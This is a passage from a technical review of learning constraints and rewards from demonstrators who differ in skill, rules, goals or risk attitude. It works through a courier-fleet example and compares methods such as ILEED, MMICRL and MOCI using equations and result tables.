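A delivery firm that tracks its vans records trips from a whole fleet. Suppose every courier accepts the same ban on the square, but some know the town much better than others. If an observer pools the trips and treats them as one person's, the weaker couriers' trips will distort the inferred rule, even if the data include a good courier's trips.

If one courier takes the ring road every day and four take the back lane every day out of habit, the ring road accounts for 20% of the trips. The observer can't infer a hard ban on the ring road, because someone has driven on it, but a penalty is still consistent with the data. With β = 1 and the square forbidden, a penalty of 3.39 on the ring road reproduces the 20%. A robot courier that learned this penalty would value the ring road at 2.61 and take the back lane.

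Random errors are also a problem when demonstrators differ in skill. Suppose a skilled courier takes the ring road on 99 trips out of 100 and the back lane once, while a novice takes the ring road on 60 and the back lane on 40. Separate fits give a β of 2.30 for her and 0.20 for him. A single β fitted to all 200 trips is 0.68, which predicts that each courier takes the back lane on 20.5% of trips, about twenty times her actual rate and half of his.

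The compromise, β = 0.68, produces false bans on both better and worse roads. If the novice alone serves a second address with a similar pair of roads and takes the worse road on his first three trips, a ban on the better road makes those trips 116 times as probable at β = 0.68, but only 16 times as probable at his own β. If the skilled courier alone serves a third address and takes the better road on twenty trips in a row, a ban on the worse road makes her trips 98 times as probable at β = 0.68, but only 1.2 times as probable at her own β.

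Most work on demonstrators of unequal skill addresses problems related to constraint inference. Of the next three methods, two learn rewards, one learns a policy, and none infers a constraint.

### One β for each person

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate a person's skill and preferences together. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ, and the observer updates a joint belief about θ and the person's β:

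$$P(\theta,\beta\mid\Xi)\;\propto\;P(\theta,\beta)\prod_{(s,a)\in\Xi} e^{\,\beta\,[Q_{\theta,\beta}(s,a)-V_{\theta,\beta}(s)]}.$$

Ξ is the set of this person's trajectories, Q is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of the state as a whole. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues write the formula with a temperature, 1/β, so a high temperature means low skill.

Simulated people steered a robot through maps with no-go areas, preferred roads and slow zones. Jointly estimating skill (β) and preferences usually placed a person in the right skill group (low, medium or high) after about five runs, but good estimates of the preferences took about fifteen. Regret, which measures how badly the inferred preferences would guide behavior, was about 100 times larger when the observer assumed a wrong β instead. This comparison favors joint estimation, because the wrong β always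 came from a different skill group and the joint method had the true answer among its candidates. When the true answer was left out, the joint method's regret rose about sixfold.

The test on real people is more directly relevant to constraints. Users drew roads and restricted areas on a warehouse floor plan, knowing that the robot was not to enter the restricted areas. Each user then steered the robot to a target once. The table shows the six usable records, where β is the reciprocal of the estimated temperature.

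| User | β | Weight on short path | Weight on restricted areas | Weight on preferred roads | Restricted-area violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01 | 3.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 02 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 05 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 6 |
| 06 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 07 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Users 07 and 08 never entered restricted areas, yet the method gave little or no weight to avoiding them, a rule the users had written themselves. The belief about user 07 had two peaks, one where the user was skilled and didn't care about the preferred roads, and one where the user was unskilled and didn't care about the restricted areas. One trajectory wasn't enough to tell which was right. Routes planned from the inferred preferences still avoided every restricted area on that floor plan, so the missing weight would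 matter only on a different floor plan.

### Skill that varies from place to place

A courier may know the north of the town well and the south hardly at all. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for this with a method called ILEED. It gives person i a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 in each state s:

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),\qquad \pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

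The vector f(s) describes which skills the state calls for, ω_i describes how much of each skill the person has, and σ maps their combination to a skill level between 0 and 1. At level 1 the person follows the best policy π*, and at level 0 they pick one of the |A| actions at random. The learner fits f, ω and π* together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. This requires a record of who provided each demonstration, but no ratings of their skill.

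A demonstrator who perfectly follows a random policy can make the same choices as one who imperfectly follows a nearly deterministic policy. If a courier takes the ring road on 80% of trips and the back lane on 20%, she may have ρ = 1 and a best policy that mixes the roads in those proportions, or ρ = 0.6 and a best policy of always taking the ring road. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover π* if it already knows f and if the states share skills in a way that ties their ρ values together. More demonstrators make the ambiguity less likely.

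The experiment on varying skill used three small simulated rooms in a row, where the agent had to unlock a door, pass through a gap in a strip of lava, and reach a green square. Each of three demonstrators was expert in one room and acted well only some of the time in the other two. The table gives the average reward.

| Chance of acting well outside own room | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
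| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Combining the demonstrators' strengths helped when the demonstrators were bad outside their own rooms and hurt slightly when they were good everywhere. Their errors were random actions, exactly as the model assumes.

In the other experiments, each person had a single skill value, because letting it vary didn't help. Six people of mixed ability steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Over seven combinations of their data, ILEED scored 66.4 on average, against 61.6 for a strong method that ignores who gave each demonstration. On the full set of 300 demonstrations, both methods scored 78.0, so knowing who gave each one helped only with smaller or weaker groups.

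### A declared shortfall for each person

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the model of how people err. Somebody declares how far each person k may fall short of the best possible reward, and the learner keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the declarations:

$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_{k}\Big\{\,r:\ \max_{\pi}J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_k,r)\le\delta_k\Big\}.$$

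Here δ_k is an absolute gap instead of a fraction, on a scale where the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1. Each new demonstrator adds conditions, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink. It contains the true reward as long as no demonstrator's declared gap is too small.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is strong when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average shortfall. The second doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to conflict with the behavior of some demonstrator whose declared shortfall is close to the real one. Declarations that greatly overstate the shortfall rule out few rewards.

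They also show that one β per person isn't always enough. In their example, one good demonstrator nearly always chooses the better of two actions and many bad ones always choose the worse. Each bad demonstrator counts for less because of a low β, but with enough of them the maximum-entropy method still ranks the worse action higher. The same can happen with the couriers. If the skilled courier has her β of 2.30, and twelve others with an assigned β of 0.20 each take the back lane on all of their 100 trips, the fitted penalty on the ring road rises above 2, and the back lane then looks like the better road.

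The argument holds only if the weak demonstrators all make the same mistake. Random mistakes largely cancel out. In one of ILEED's tests, on an obstacle course, one competent demonstrator among ten gave a reward of 0.91, compared with 0.94 when all ten were competent. Rankings have a related weakness. In another example by Kim and colleagues, a ranking method puts all the reward on a second-best action because more of the available comparisons favor it.

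The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. The demonstrators ignored shortcuts they didn't know about. The measure was how far the truly best behavior fell short of the highest possible score under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Intersection: 1 person | 20 people | Maximum entropy: 1 person | 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
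| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the lower row, none of the 20 demonstrators was skilled, but together they knew every shortcut. The maximum-entropy method barely improved because 19 of them walked past any given shortcut.

A second experiment trained a small language model to score chains of arithmetic tool calls. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and made a dummy call for the rest. On average, the learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. A model that gave every answer the same score would get 50%.

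The grid experiment gave every person the same declared shortfall of 0.1 and the same β of 1, even in the upper row, where one person knew a single shortcut and another knew all 20. It therefore shows that intersecting conditions is useful, but doesn't test whether separate skill levels help. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true levels may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the result holds up.

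### From reward conditions to cost conditions

The intersection idea carries over to constraints. Now the reward is known and the cost is not, and a known bound δ_k, again as a fraction of the best allowed reward, gives each rule-abiding demonstrator a separate set of inequalities on c:

$$J(\pi_k,c)\le d,\qquad J(\pi,c)>d\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ with }\ J(\pi,r)>\frac{J(\pi_k,r)}{1-\delta_k}.$$

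Expected cost is linear in c, so every inequality is too. As with rewards, adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate cost functions, and the true one remains if no δ_k is too small.

Separate bounds matter most when people work in different places. Suppose two couriers serve separate districts, each with its own square, ring road and back lane worth 10, 6 and 4, and the observer learns the rule street by street. The skilled courier always takes her ring road. The novice always takes a farm track worth 3, half of what he could earn. These are the routes that the inequalities forbid, with a budget of zero:

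| Bounds | Her district | His district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for both | Square | Square, ring road and back lane |
| 0.55 for both | None | Square |
| 0 for her, 0.55 for him | Square | Square |

No single value works for both the novice and the skilled courier. Below 0.5, the observer infers that the novice's ring road is forbidden, and from 0.4 upwards it can no longer infer from the skilled courier's trips that her square is off limits.

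If both couriers drive between the same two points, only the lower of their two thresholds matters, so the novice's inequalities on better routes usually add nothing. His trips are still useful because they show that the farm track is allowed, which hers never would. Comparing the two sets of trips would also reveal a bound that is too tight for him, because his trips would imply a ban on the ring road that hers contradict, and no cost function could satisfy both. The observer can't make this check if the couriers drive in separate districts.

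ILEED's model has a built-in slip rate, because its random actions include forbidden ones. With three routes and ρ = 0.85, even a route that the best policy never takes gets 5% of the trips. Because ρ depends on the state, the slip rate can be higher in streets the courier doesn't know.

Skill is harder to recover in constraint inference, because a rule can affect choices the same way a lack of skill does. A penalty of 1 on the ring road halves its advantage over the back lane, and doubling both couriers' βs then restores every prediction for the 99-to-1 and 60-to-40 records. Any penalty below 2 fits equally well if both βs are increased to match. We can infer from the trips that her β is about eleven times his, but not how large either one is. Data from more people on the same roads would not change this.

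The observer may even mistake which courier is the skilled one. An observer might fit a β of zero or more to each of two couriers, the one with the 99-to-1 record and one who took the back lane on all 100 trips. With no penalty on the ring road, the habitual courier appears to choose at random, and the best log-likelihood is −74.9. With a large penalty, the skilled courier appears to choose at random, and the best log-likelihood is −69.3. The fit is better with the penalty because the habitual courier's choices are more consistent than the skilled courier's. A preference for few constraints could reverse this result, but the observer would have to choose how strong to make it.

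The inference that the square is banned is more reliable. Under the model, as long as β isn't negative, a person chooses a better route at least as often as a worse one. At β = 0.2, the novice would still drive through an unrestricted square on 57% of his trips. His low skill makes each trip that avoids the square weaker evidence of a ban, but it can't explain a hundred such trips.

### Constraints and costs from mixed-quality data

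Some recent methods for learning constraints don't account for unequal skill. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, simulates random inputs and keeps the runs that achieve a lower task cost than the demonstration. Like Chou and colleagues, it assumes that each of these runs breaks a constraint. It then searches for constraint parameters that allow every demonstrated state and forbid at least one state in each run. If the dataset includes a clumsy demonstrator, some of these runs may break no constraint. The search can then have no solution if a better demonstrator visited the same states, and can return a false constraint if nobody did.

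ICSDICE, the offline method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, learns from two sets of trajectories, one from an optimal, rule-abiding expert and one from policies that may break the rule. It looks for unsafe regions in behavior that earns more reward than the expert's. A slow but lawful trip should do little harm in the second set, but in the expert set it lowers the reward that other trips are compared against, so the method can mistake good lawful trips for violations. Someone therefore has to sort the trips by skill beforehand.

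Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, ask for much less sorting. Their learner receives a few trajectories that someone has marked as violating the constraints, and a large unmarked pile that mixes good and bad ones. It sees neither rewards nor costs. The method compares groups, called bags, of K trajectories:

1. It draws one bag from the marked violations and one from the unmarked pile.
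2. A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average total cost of its trajectories.
3. Training raises the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the marked bag has the higher score.
4. The learner then imitates the unmarked trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost.

The method compares bags of trajectories because an unmarked trajectory may also be a violation. If only 20% of the unmarked trajectories are good, a bag of ten contains at least one good trajectory 89% of the time. When all violations cost about the same, 89% is also the probability that the marked bag has the higher cost. Burnwal and colleagues report median safety performance 3.7 times better than the best competing method, on tasks that include simulated robots with speed limits.

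The learned cost depends on which violations people marked. Suppose the marked trips all go through the square, while some of the unmarked ones cut through a school street that is also closed to vehicles. Training lowers the cost of whatever is more common in the unmarked trips than in the marked ones, so the school street gets a low cost, as if it were safe.

*SafeMIL* also defines both good and bad trajectories as having high reward, so they differ in whether they obey the constraints. A lawful but low-reward trip by the back lane fits neither definition. The weights depend only on the learned cost, so if that cost is low for both the lane and the ring road, a robot courier will copy the two routes in the same proportion as the fleet used them.

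## Datasets from demonstrators with different rules or goals

The couriers in the last section differed only in skill. A real fleet may also include couriers who follow different rules, or who follow the same rule but have different goals. Liu and colleagues treat these as separate problems in their survey. If the rules differ, the observer needs to infer one constraint for each group. If only the goals differ, there is a single constraint to infer, but the variety of goals makes it harder to identify.

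### One rule inferred from two groups

Suppose twenty couriers make five trips each. Five ignore the ban on the square and drive through it every time. The other fifteen obey the ban and always take the ring road. The pooled record contains 25 trips through the square and 75 on the ring road.

A hard-constraint method can't forbid a route that somebody took, so the five who ignore the ban prevent the method from inferring it for anyone. In Scobee and Sastry's procedure with β = 1, the only candidate left is the back lane. Forbidding it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence by only 0.002, so the procedure stops without inferring any rule, and a robot courier drives through the square every day. The only sign of trouble is the poor fit, with the divergence still at 2.46 because the model predicts that 98% of trips use the square.

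The same thing happens with numerical limits. If cars may drive at 100 km/h and trucks at 80, the pooled data support a limit of 100, and a robot truck would adopt it. Even the deliberately strict method by Lindner and co-workers doesn't prevent these errors, because it accepts any mixture of the demonstrated policies, including one that puts all its weight on the five couriers who ignore the ban.

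A budget method instead returns the fleet's average. If each trip through the square costs 1, that average is 0.25, and a robot courier with this budget takes the square one day in four, which none of the twenty couriers does. Because five couriers always break the rule and fifteen never do, the budget still predicts the fleet's total correctly when the ring road gets slower, but it is wrong about every individual. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* leaves demonstrations from several experts to future work.

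Learned policies can have a similar problem. According to *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021), many reward-learning methods use maximum likelihood to fit a policy with a single mode, so the policy must average over behaviors it can't represent separately. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, such a policy may steer straight at it.

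Representing both kinds of behavior doesn't solve the problem if the robot copies both. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping its divergence from the demonstrations below a tolerance, and the policy can reproduce several kinds of demonstrated behavior. A robot that copied the fleet exactly would enter the square on 25% of trips. With a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring the method's entropy terms, the robot could raise that share to 47% to get the square's higher reward.

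### Trips alone can't reveal the groups

A single courier who takes the square one day in four would produce the same 100 trips. If the trips are unlabeled, both explanations have a log-likelihood of −56.2. If the observer knows which five trips belong to each courier, the log-likelihood rises to −11.2 for the explanation with two groups, but stays at −56.2 for the one in which everybody takes the square a quarter of the time. The observer doesn't need names, as long as the record links several choices by the same person.

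With enough data on one individual, the observer can skip the grouping and infer a constraint for that individual alone. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) does this for pairs of physically coupled robots, where one has limits that the observer doesn't know. In a test with two mobile robot arms, the error in the inferred limits (a normalized count of mismatches) fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. The method also uses the other robot's behavior, because that robot has to adjust to its partner. Using this behavior roughly halved the error in a test with fixed arms.

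### Learning a constraint for each hidden type

Many datasets don't record who produced each trajectory. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents MMICRL, a method that sorts the trajectories into types and learns a constraint for each type. It assumes that all types pursue the same known reward, so they can differ only in their constraints. It also assumes that no two types behave identically.

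The learner has a policy π(a | s, z) that depends on a type label z, and repeats four steps:

1. **Density.** The learner generates trajectories with the policy for each type. A neural network then learns the density p(s, a | z), which is how often type z visits each state-action pair. The network is a normalizing flow, which builds a complicated distribution by transforming a simple one.
2. **Assignment.** Each demonstration τ goes to the type that makes it most probable:

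$$\hat z(\tau)=\arg\max_z \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\log p(s,a\mid z).$$

3. **Constraint.** For each type, the learner applies the neural maximum-entropy update described earlier to a separate safety estimate φ(s, a | z), using only the demonstrations assigned to that type.
4. **Policy.** The policy for each type maximizes reward within that type's constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types.

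In the fleet example, suppose the starting policy for type 1 happens to use the square more, and the ring road less, than the starting policy for type 2. The learner then assigns the square trips to type 1 and the ring-road trips to type 2. The type 1 policy uses the square as its demonstrators do, so the square stays allowed for type 1. The type 2 policy also uses the square at first, but its demonstrators never do, so φ falls there until the square is forbidden for type 2.

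The method sorts whole trajectories because single steps can be misleading. For example, if every courier leaves the depot by the same street, a step on that street doesn't help identify a courier's type. Qiao and colleagues base the density model on a theorem that a policy and its state-action frequencies determine each other. Types with different policies therefore have different densities, though a limited number of demonstrations may not show the difference.

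The simplest bonus for distinctive behavior is a multiple of log p(z | τ), the log probability that the density model assigns to the correct type. Qiao and colleagues found this hard to tune because the density model is inaccurate early in training and the penalty for a low probability can outweigh the reward. They used a contrastive score instead. The algorithm picks the step in each demonstration that is most typical of its type relative to the other types, and uses it as an example of that type. The policy then earns a bonus for steps that resemble its own type's examples more than those of the other types.

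The bonus could also weaken the inferred rule, because the update lowers φ only where the learner goes. If the bonus alone were worth more than 4 points, the type 2 policy would choose the ring road without any ban, and the update might never lower φ in the square. The policy would behave correctly, but the learned constraint would be too lenient for a robot that used it without the bonus.

### Tests with opposed rules

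Qiao and colleagues first tested MMICRL in four 7-by-7 gridworlds. Three had two types of constraint and the fourth had three. The methods without type identification recovered only one constraint. A version that identified types from individual steps often failed to reach the destination, while MMICRL's paths closely resembled the demonstrations.

They then gave each of four simulated robots two types, with forbidden zones on opposite sides of the start. The table shows the share of test runs that broke the rule, for the first type and then the second, with three random seeds.

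| Robot | One constraint for everyone | Types from single steps | MMICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 100%, 50% | 25%, 93% | 0%, 0% |
| Ant | 0%, 67% | 34%, 37% | 0%, 0% |
| Swimmer | 79%, 100% | 73%, 100% | 55%, 28% |
| Walker | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 31%, 25% |

On Ant, the single-constraint method obeyed the first type's rule but often broke the second's. MMICRL had the lowest violation rate averaged over the two types on every robot, but it still broke the rules in a quarter to a half of the Swimmer and Walker runs. Replacing the contrastive bonus with the simpler one gave violation rates of 33% and 34% on HalfCheetah and 52% and 50% on Walker, so the contrastive bonus made a clear difference.

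These types were easy to tell apart because one ran forward and the other backward. The forbidden zones for Swimmer and Walker began closer to the start, at ±0.01 and ±0.1, compared with ±3 for the other two robots. That may be one reason the results were worse, but Qiao and colleagues didn't test it.

In a robustness test of MMICRL, 20% of the demonstrations were given random wrong labels in the first round of training. These early mistakes had little effect on the final result. The method reassigns every demonstration in each round, so the test shows that it can correct a bad start, but not how it performs when the trajectories themselves are ambiguous.

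The test on the German highway data was preliminary. The researchers looked for one type of car that kept at least 20 m from other cars and another that kept at least 40 m. In all four settings they tried, the learned policy for the first type stayed above 20 m, and the policy for the second mostly stayed above 40 m.

Once the types are separated, someone still has to decide which rule a robot should follow. If the five couriers have permits for the square, a robot without one should avoid it, as the other fifteen do. If the five are breaking the law, every robot should avoid it. MMICRL finds one group with a ban and another without, but the trips don't show why the groups differ.

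### One rule, different goals

Now suppose that every courier obeys the ban. Half want the fastest route and have the usual rewards of 10 for the square, 6 for the ring road and 4 for the back lane. The other half prefer quiet streets, and their rewards are 9, 3 and 7. The first group mostly takes the ring road and the second mostly takes the back lane.

In this case, pooling the demonstrations helps a hard-constraint method. Some couriers use the ring road and others use the back lane, so neither can be forbidden, and only the square could be. The multi-task method by Kim and colleagues benefits from variety in the same way. But the observer still needs to know that the goals differ. If only quiet couriers work in one district and the observer assumes they have the fast couriers' rewards, the ring road there will look forbidden.

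Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study a similar mixture, in which people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating them. Each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty for unsafe steps. They prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from everybody ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if the shared penalty is more than twice the length of a trajectory times the largest personal reward for a step.

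The pooled model also learns the majority's goals. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies more than a certain share of the comparisons, the model ranks all trajectories as that group does. For the three routes, that share is two thirds if the shared penalty is large enough that everybody ranks the square last. If more than two thirds of the comparisons come from fast couriers, the model ranks the ring road above the back lane, and a robot trained on it would take the ring road even for a quiet customer's deliveries.

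In their experiments, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it overrated those that suited the majority's goal. Adding the model's score to a new task's reward worked badly when the data were unbalanced, and was sensitive to how the two were weighted. Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills from the preferences, then train a second policy to combine the skills using only the new task's reward. Each skill should respect the shared rule, so combinations of skills should too. This substantially reduced safety costs in simulation, but it produces no explicit constraint to inspect or apply elsewhere.

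### Multi-Objective Constraint Inference

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from May 2026, presents a method called MOCI that recovers an explicit shared constraint and each group's preferences from unlabeled demonstrations. The reward for type k is w_k · f(τ), where f(τ) counts features of the trajectory, such as steps on grass, and w_k holds the type's weights. If m_k is the share of demonstrations that come from type k, then

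$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot f(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau\text{ avoids }C]}{Z(C,w_k)}.$$

The set of forbidden states C has no subscript, because everyone obeys the same rule. The algorithm is a form of expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing the types and updating everything else:

1. It calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each type. With the rewards above, equal shares and β = 1, a back-lane trip has an 89% chance of coming from a quiet courier.
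2. It updates the shares and fits each type's weights with maximum-entropy reward learning. Each demonstration counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the type.
3. It adds forbidden states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, but scores each state by the likelihood of the whole mixture.

The algorithm can add a state to C only if no demonstrator visited it. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, only a stopping threshold keeps the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited state. With the highest threshold tested (2.0), it wrongly forbade the fewest states.

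The main test used a 6-by-6 grid with water, grass, rocks and normal ground. Ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks, and neither could enter the water. MOCI recovered the water cells and each agent's main preference, but it also marked as forbidden some harmless cells that neither agent had visited.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a mean squared constraint error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method ICRL. If each cell is either forbidden or allowed, these errors correspond to less than one wrong cell for MOCI, about six for the maximum-likelihood method and nine for ICRL.

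A further experiment casts doubt on how much of this gain comes from modeling several types. The researchers ran MOCI on 50 mixed datasets, once with two types and once with one.

| Measure | One type | Two types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood per demonstration | −203.73 | −203.70 |
| Constraint error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Inferred bans that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Real bans found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

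With one type, the error was about the same as MOCI's 0.027 in the comparison with the older methods. Most of MOCI's advantage over them must therefore come from something other than the number of types, perhaps from learning the reward instead of assuming it. The researchers report that two types gave a statistically significant improvement in likelihood, but the differences in constraint error were much smaller than the variation between datasets (standard deviation over 0.03).

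MOCI and MMICRL each handle one kind of mixture and give wrong results on the other. In the fleet with five rule-breakers, MOCI would rule out a ban on the square because somebody drove through it, and would infer that the fifteen law-abiding couriers dislike the square. Given the quiet couriers' demonstrations and the fast couriers' rewards, MMICRL would infer that the quiet couriers may not use the ring road, the same false ban that a habit can produce. An observer who doesn't know whether the rules or the goals differ therefore assumes one or the other by choosing a method.

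### Choosing the number of types

Both methods need the number of types to be set in advance. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, the learner used the same number of types as the demonstrations contained. The MOCI paper lists this requirement as a limitation and suggests replacing its clustering with a Bayesian model that can add types as the data require. *CoMI-IRL* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) describes the same problem in reward learning, where recent neural methods for demonstrators with several intentions typically need the true number of behavior modes, which limits how well they adapt to new behavior.

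Likelihood can be a poor guide to how many types of demonstrator produced a dataset. In the MOCI test, adding a second type improved the log-likelihood by 0.033 per demonstration, or about 0.7 for a dataset of 20, but it also added five parameters (four terrain weights and one share). Akaike's criterion requires a gain of at least one per added parameter, or five in this case, so an observer with a single dataset of 20 would choose one type, although the data came from two.

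MMICRL has the opposite weakness. Its likelihood includes no penalty for assigning a trajectory to a type, so with one type for each route, it could fit every courier's trips perfectly by forbidding each type to use any route better than its own.

### Overlap, context and skill

Overlap between types is sometimes harmless. Suppose that gaps are spread evenly between 20 and 80 m for drivers who must keep 20 m, and between 40 and 80 m for drivers who must keep 40 m. A drive with ten recorded gaps, all above 40 m, is 58 times as probable under the stricter type, so it is assigned to that type even if the driver belongs to the other one. A wrong assignment here does no harm, because the drive satisfies the stricter rule.

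The opposite mistake, assigning a car to the trucks, is dangerous. It can happen when other features outweigh the gap in the sorting, since the density model uses all 76 features that the highway benchmark records. For example, a car that drives slowly in the right-hand lane may look like a truck. If it keeps a gap of 25 m and the method assigns it to the trucks, the trucks' inferred limit drops from 40 m to 25 m.

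One person can also follow different rules at different times. Suppose vehicles may enter the square before 9 a.m., and a quarter of every courier's trips are that early. Clustering the trips would produce one type of courier that uses the square and one that avoids it, although all the couriers follow the same rules. Each type's rule would be right for its own trips, but a robot would not know which rule to follow at 10 a.m. If each trajectory is instead a whole shift, every shift contains both kinds of trip, and the observer wrongly infers that the square is always open.

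If the dataset includes the time, a single time-dependent constraint explains all the demonstrations. This works only for conditions that were recorded. Liu and colleagues list constraints that change with traffic, weather or other agents as an open problem, and suggest using neural networks that take the history of events into account.

A lack of skill can also look like a separate rule. In the last section, a skilled courier took the ring road on 99 trips out of 100 and a novice took it on 60, and both obeyed the ban on the square. If the trips aren't labeled by courier, MMICRL with two types can put the 159 ring-road trips in one type and the 41 back-lane trips in the other. It then infers that the second type is forbidden to use the ring road. But 40 of those 41 trips came from the novice, who used the ring road on most trips, and the other came from the skilled courier.

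Labeling each trip with the courier's name would expose this error, because a courier who has used the ring road can't be banned from it. A novice who always takes the back lane would still look like someone with a stricter rule. MOCI is less vulnerable to differences in skill, because it can describe an inconsistent demonstrator as a type with small weights. At β = 0.2, for example, the rewards of 6 and 4 act like weights of 1.2 and 0.8. The novice would then appear to care little about which road he takes, and MOCI would not need to change its list of forbidden places.

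## Risk-averse demonstrators and rule-following ones

Couriers with the same skill, goals and rules can still choose different roads because some are more risk-averse than others. Constraint inference usually assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, meaning she compares routes by their average reward and doesn't care how much the reward varies. A risk-averse courier gives up some average reward to avoid a small chance of a very bad day, and an observer may wrongly infer that a rule forbids the road she avoided.

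### A fast road and a safe road

Suppose a courier can take a fast road or a safe road to an address. The fast road gives a reward of 10 on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth she gets stuck behind an accident and the reward is −20. The safe road always gives 6. The fast road averages 7, so a risk-neutral courier takes it every day.

One way to model a risk-averse courier is with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst given fraction of cases. For an uncertain cost Z, with a reward counted as a negative cost, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give a formula that also works when outcomes are discrete:

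$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. The worst 10% of days on the fast road are the accident days, with an average reward of −20. The worst 20% also include some good days, which raises the average to −5.

Suppose the courier puts a weight of 0.9 on the overall average and 0.1 on the average of the worst 10% of days. She values the fast road at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−20) = 4.3, which is less than the safe road's 6, so she takes the safe road every day. A risk-neutral courier who isn't allowed on the fast road does the same. More days of data won't distinguish the two couriers, because both will keep taking the safe road.

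The courier gives up one point of average reward each day she takes the safe road. An observer who assumes she is risk-neutral, with β = 1, expects her to take the fast road on 73% of days if no rule bans it. For this observer, twenty safe-road days in a row are therefore about 250 billion times as probable under a ban as without one. But if she put a weight of 0.3 on the worst cases, she would take the safe road on all twenty days with 98% probability even without a ban.

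Suppose a new towing service clears accidents quickly, so the reward on an accident day rises from −20 to −1. The table shows the value each kind of courier assigns to the fast road, and which road she takes if she always picks the one she values more.

| Courier | Accident day pays −20 | Accident day pays −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral, no rule | 7, fast | 8.9, fast |
| Weight of 0.1 on the worst 10% | 4.3, safe | 7.91, fast |
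| Weight of 0.3 on the worst 10% | −1.1, safe | 5.93, safe |
| Risk-neutral, penalty of 2 on the fast road | 5, safe | 6.9, fast |
| Risk-neutral, fast road banned | safe | safe |

The courier with a weight of 0.1 switches to the fast road, while the one who obeys a ban stays where she is. But any weight above about 0.04 keeps a courier off the fast road at first, and any weight above about 0.29 keeps her off it after the change too. A courier who doesn't switch may therefore be obeying a ban or be strongly risk-averse. A switch rules out a hard ban, but it doesn't prove that she is risk-averse, because a penalty between 1 and 2.9 on the fast road produces the same switch.

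### Coherent risk measures

CVaR belongs to a family called coherent risk measures, which Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, use to model people. A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and the demonstrator picks the action with the lowest number. It is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

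- **Monotonicity.** If Z never costs more than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every outcome doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity.** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two gambles never makes them riskier than they are separately.

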